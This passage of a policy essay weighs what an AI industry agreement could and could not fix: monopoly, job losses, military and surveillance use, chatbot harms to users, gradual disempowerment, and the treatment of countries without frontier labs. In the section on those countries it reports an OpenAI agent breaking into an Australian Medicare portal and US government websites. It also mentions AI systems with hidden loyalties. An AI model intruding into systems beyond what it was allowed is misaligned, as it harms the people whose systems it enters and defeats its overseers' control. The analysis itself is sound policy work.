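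Giving more people access to AI would only partly solve this. The Decoder noted that the principles Altman published for OpenAI in April 2026 offer wide access to AI but not a choice of competing providers. Even if a billion people used Halden's model, Halden could still raise the price, change how the model answers political questions or cut off a customer.

Courts could use competition law to break up a monopoly, but perhaps not in time. Davidson and colleagues point out that complex antitrust cases often take years, and that American law allows a monopoly if the company has not behaved anti-competitively. A company whose AI systems did years of research in months might be far more powerful by the time a court ruled.

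Amodei has compared the danger to the East India Company, which took on many of the powers of a state. He thinks that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of very capable AI, and wants AI companies to have more internal checks than private businesses usually do. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. An agreement could require every member to have a similar body, but it could not restrain a president who controlled the most powerful AI. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want legislatures to have the technical staff to oversee frontier projects. They advise governments not to merge these projects into one unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

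### Job losses and the distribution of gains

Suppose an insurance company employs 10,000 claims handlers at $60,000 a year each. It replaces them with Halden's AI agents for $150 million a year, saving $450 million a year. The workers eventually find other jobs at $45,000, so together they earn $150 million a year less than before.

The insurer's savings would cover the workers' losses three times over, but the insurer has no obligation to compensate them. Halden would have to spend all its revenue from the contract to compensate them, and if it turned the contract down, Mirel could take it. If all the developers jointly refused, they would probably break competition law, and the exemption that Banks and Schiff propose does not cover job losses.

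Amodei's main proposals therefore depend on governments. One is wage insurance, which pays people the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. In the example, this would cost $150 million a year, which a government could raise by taxing a third of the insurer's savings. He also suggests tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, grants for training, and better ways of matching people to jobs. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he thinks a large part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support. Taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for it.

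Anthropic has said it will put substantial money behind its policy framework for job displacement. That may help to get a law passed, but no company could pay for the support displaced workers would need. If five million people each lost $15,000 a year, replacing the lost income would cost $75 billion a year, almost four times Halden's $20 billion revenue.

Developers could do more to measure how AI affects jobs. Anthropic already publishes an index of how people use Claude. If Halden, Mirel and Tarn all reported their customers' use in the same categories, economists could see which occupations were handing over the most work to AI. They would still need government records to find out whether the people in those occupations had lost their jobs or moved to better ones. Each developer could also warn the government privately before releasing a system likely to replace many workers, but it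 should not tell its rivals because of competition law.

Companies can sometimes pay for an economic harm when the cost is small and easy to trace. Anthropic has promised to cover electricity price increases caused by its data centres, and an industry body could ask its other members to do the same. It is much harder to say which developer caused a layoff, or whether the job would have disappeared anyway.

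Money would not replace everything people get from work. Amodei considers purpose and control over one's own life ultimately more important than income, but thinks policy can do little about them directly except give society more time to adjust. Slower AI development would provide more time, even if developers agreed to it only to prevent a loss of control over AI systems.

### Military and surveillance use

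When a government buys AI for its army or police, the people most at risk are often those outside its own supporters, such as foreign civilians, political opponents or members of a minority. The developer gains a large customer, and the government gains abilities that existing laws may not limit.

Amodei gives two examples. An army of automated drones might follow an unlawful order to fire on a crowd, which trained soldiers might refuse to do. The US government can buy personal data that people have shared with private companies, and AI could analyse this data on a huge scale to work out intimate details of every citizen's life.

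Developers could agree to forbid such uses in their contracts. Davidson and colleagues favour these terms partly because a government cannot change them by itself. But a government that dislikes the terms can respond in several ways.

A government that is refused by one AI company can buy from another. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day. OpenAI said its contract contained similar limits, but The Decoder noted that it still faced criticism over the deal.

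If every frontier developer had refused the Pentagon together, it would have had fewer alternatives. But a joint refusal to serve a customer can be an illegal boycott, and the Justice Department, whose lawyers represent the Pentagon, could bring the case. Officials could also download an open-weight model and use it without permission. It would be somewhat less capable, but surveillance may not require the best model.

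The developers would also have to agree on what to refuse. Amodei thinks a democracy may need fully autonomous weapons to defend itself against a foreign attack, and he wants democracies to cooperate on AI-powered drones. Another lab's staff might refuse to work on any weapon. Many voters would object to either company making that choice for an elected government, and people in the countries where the weapons were used would have no vote.

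A more modest agreement could require each member to publish the limits in its government contracts, leaving out operational secrets. Legislators could then see whether one company had accepted weaker limits than the others, but they would still have to write the rules that bind the state. Amodei wants laws that ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the country, put such weapons under the oversight of courts and senior officers, and stop the government from avoiding privacy protections by buying data. He also thinks people facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. Davidson and colleagues add that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies should buy from several developers in case one supplier's systems have a hidden loyalty.

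### Everyday harms to users

An industry agreement could reduce some of these harms at little expense. Developers have a reason to cooperate, since none of them wants to be in the news because its product encouraged a child to self-harm. They could use the same tests for how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager, warn one another when long conversations weaken a model's safeguards, and agree on when to involve a person.

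AI companies have less reason to agree on measures that reduce use. Suppose one company, Tarn, earns 10% of its revenue from lonely users who talk to its chatbot for hours every night. A one-hour limit would help some of these users, but it would also reduce Tarn's income even if its competitors, Halden and Mirel, adopted the same limit. The industry body might settle for a reminder to take a break.

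Consumer law is well suited to these harms because there is usually a specific product, a company responsible for it and a person who can complain. A parent can sue Halden without knowing how its model works or asking an industry body for permission. Fortune (2026) reported that by February 2026 several lawsuits had named OpenAI and Altman as defendants, with allegations including negligence, wrongful death and assisted suicide. The families still have to prove their claims, but a court can make a company hand over internal documents and pay damages.

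Regulators can also demand documents before anyone proves that a company did wrong. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The inquiry relies on the agency's existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so the agency did not have to wait for Congress to pass an AI law. The British MP Liam Byrne, by contrast, could only ask Anthropic for its full risk report.

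The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can order the company to stop, then seek penalties if the company disobeys. An investigation does not mean that either company broke the law.

Some people never choose the product that harms them, such as a defendant whose judge consults a risk score. Rost discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will commit another crime. ProPublica journalists found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The program's method was a trade secret, so neither defendants nor the Wisconsin Supreme Court could inspect it. The court still required written warnings about the program's limitations and forbade judges to let the score decide a sentence.

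Industry standards can help either side in such cases. American courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, so a weak standard might help a developer defend itself. But courts can also find that a whole industry has not been careful enough. In 1932, a court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, on which the crews would have heard storm warnings, even though most of the owners' competitors did not provide radios either.

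A court might take years to decide who was responsible for a dangerous fault, and compensation cannot undo a child's death. An industry body could warn every developer about the fault within days. Industry regulation and lawsuits are compatible as long as membership of the body does not protect a company from being sued.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control over AI without any system escaping. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen through many small decisions to rely on AI, each reasonable by itself.

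The argument starts from the fact that companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people influence even between elections, because they can strike, stop buying or refuse to cooperate. If AI did most of the work, institutions would have less reason to take people's wishes into account. People might keep the right to vote but find it harder to use effectively if AI systems also produced most of the news and political argument they relied on.

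AI could disempower people without anyone planning it and without any AI system seeking power. A bank that insists on human loan officers may lose business to one that does not, and a worker who refuses to use an AI assistant may lose a promotion to a colleague who uses one. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI assistants for signs of disempowerment, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI agents working alone. The early stages could therefore look like ordinary progress at work.

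Suppose a country's institutions hand over to AI, each year, a tenth of the decisions that people still make. People would make about 35% of the decisions after ten years and 12% after twenty. A rule that limited the reduction to 10% a year would permit this.

An agreement among developers needs a trigger, which in Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme is a model failing a test. In this case every model might pass, because each one does what its user asks. Halden's system might approve loans at a bank, Mirel's might write most of the local news, and Tarn's might advise the officials who regulate the bank. If local people found that they could no longer influence any of these institutions, no developer could identify the model that had caused it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough. An evaluator embedded at Halden could study closely how the company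 trains its model and still learn very little about how a town governs itself.

Disempowerment is also difficult to measure. *Who's in Charge?* distinguishes it from deferring to an assistant. A patient who follows good medical advice from an AI may gain more control over her life, so developers could not measure disempowerment by counting how often people take a model's advice.

Government revenue from AI could make the problem worse. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing the use of AI, compares a country living off AI revenue to one living off oil. A government that gets most of its income from oil needs its citizens' work and taxes less, so it has less reason to serve them. *Position* claims that most people in such countries live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia, one of its examples. But Saudi citizens cannot vote out their rulers, however much financial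 support they receive. Income support could therefore protect people from poverty without preserving their influence. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. This supports the paper's argument for passing a tax before governments lose their reasons to listen to citizens.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques the mechanisms in two scenarios of gradual disempowerment, points out that such accounts assume, openly or not, that AI will keep progressing without interruption. If AI stopped improving while employers and governments still needed large numbers of people, those people would keep much of their bargaining power. Voters might also object long before they lost their influence, and demand that people remain in certain jobs, such as judge or police officer. But a country that reserved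 these jobs for people might fall behind others, which is the kind of pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Developers could help by reporting which kinds of decisions their customers hand over to AI, and by designing products that let people easily review and reverse decisions. An agreement to slow down would also give institutions more time to notice what was happening. Such an agreement would not settle which decisions people should keep, and developers have no special knowledge of that.

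### Countries with no frontier developer

Most countries have no company that could join an agreement among frontier developers, but the members' systems can still harm people there. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) that OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Days later, OpenAI left the incident off a list published with its protocol for reporting such events.

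The White House accord would not have helped Australia. Görgen notes that under the accord, auditors report to a committee of each company's own board, not to any public authority. An industry body could easily improve on this by requiring members to tell an affected government within, say, 72 hours of discovering an intrusion, through a named official. But this would work only for incidents that companies noticed. Researchers at Transluce, not OpenAI, discovered that OpenAI's agents had also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the SEC.

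Economic harm to other countries would be harder to deal with. If the insurer's 10,000 claims handlers had worked in Manila, the American government could still tax the company's savings, but it would have no duty to spend the money in the Philippines. The Philippine government would have to support the workers while losing the taxes they used to pay.

Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and the economic benefits of AI, and coordinates support for workers. Countries outside it would lose access to chips, so they would have a strong reason to join but little power to negotiate the terms. OpenAI has called for an international organisation that would coordinate the leading AI projects and could slow them down when necessary. A country with no such project would need a formal vote in that organisation, or other countries might make the decisions without it.

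These countries have some power of their own. Halden has to obey local consumer and privacy law wherever it sells, and a large market such as Brazil or India could demand prompt incident reports as a condition of doing business. Smaller countries could set the same condition together, so that a developer would lose much more by ignoring it.

### Public representatives on an industry body

Developers could address many of these concerns by inviting other people to help write the rules. A standards body might give seats to trade unions, consumer groups, specialists in child safety and governments without a frontier developer. An Australian member would probably have asked early on how the body would notify foreign governments, and a union representative would have asked about jobs. Including these groups could help a lot where developers have neglected a problem because nobody writing the rules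 had experience of it.

It would make less difference where the members' interests conflict with the public's, unless the representatives had real power. To pass Rost's tests of accountability and of people's power to contest decisions, an industry body would probably have to let its public representatives:

- read the evidence that embedded evaluators see, under a duty of confidentiality, without the company removing the parts it finds awkward
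- put a subject on the agenda and get a written answer that the body publishes
- block a rule, and publish their reasons when the other members outvote them
- appeal to a regulator or court outside the industry.

The representatives would also need to be independent, so unions, consumer groups and legislatures should choose their own. Labs would be tempted to pick agreeable ones. The representatives would need paid technical staff, because a volunteer working one day a month could not argue with Halden's engineers about a monitoring system.

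The power to block rules gives the public limited protection because it cannot be used to adopt new ones. In a body with six seats for developers and six for the public, where any new rule needs a majority of each group, the public members could stop the developers from adopting a weak test. But if they proposed a limit on how long children can talk to a chatbot, the developers could vote it down. The public members would need a deciding vote to get such a rule adopted, and if the body were voluntary, a developer that disliked the rule could then leave.

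A law could make membership in the industry body compulsory, as it is for American stockbrokers, and give legal force to the decisions of the body's public members. Those members could then require safer products and faster incident reports even if the developers objected. They still could not tax an insurer to support its former staff or decide how an army may use its weapons, unless a legislature gave the body powers that most democracies would want to keep for elected governments.
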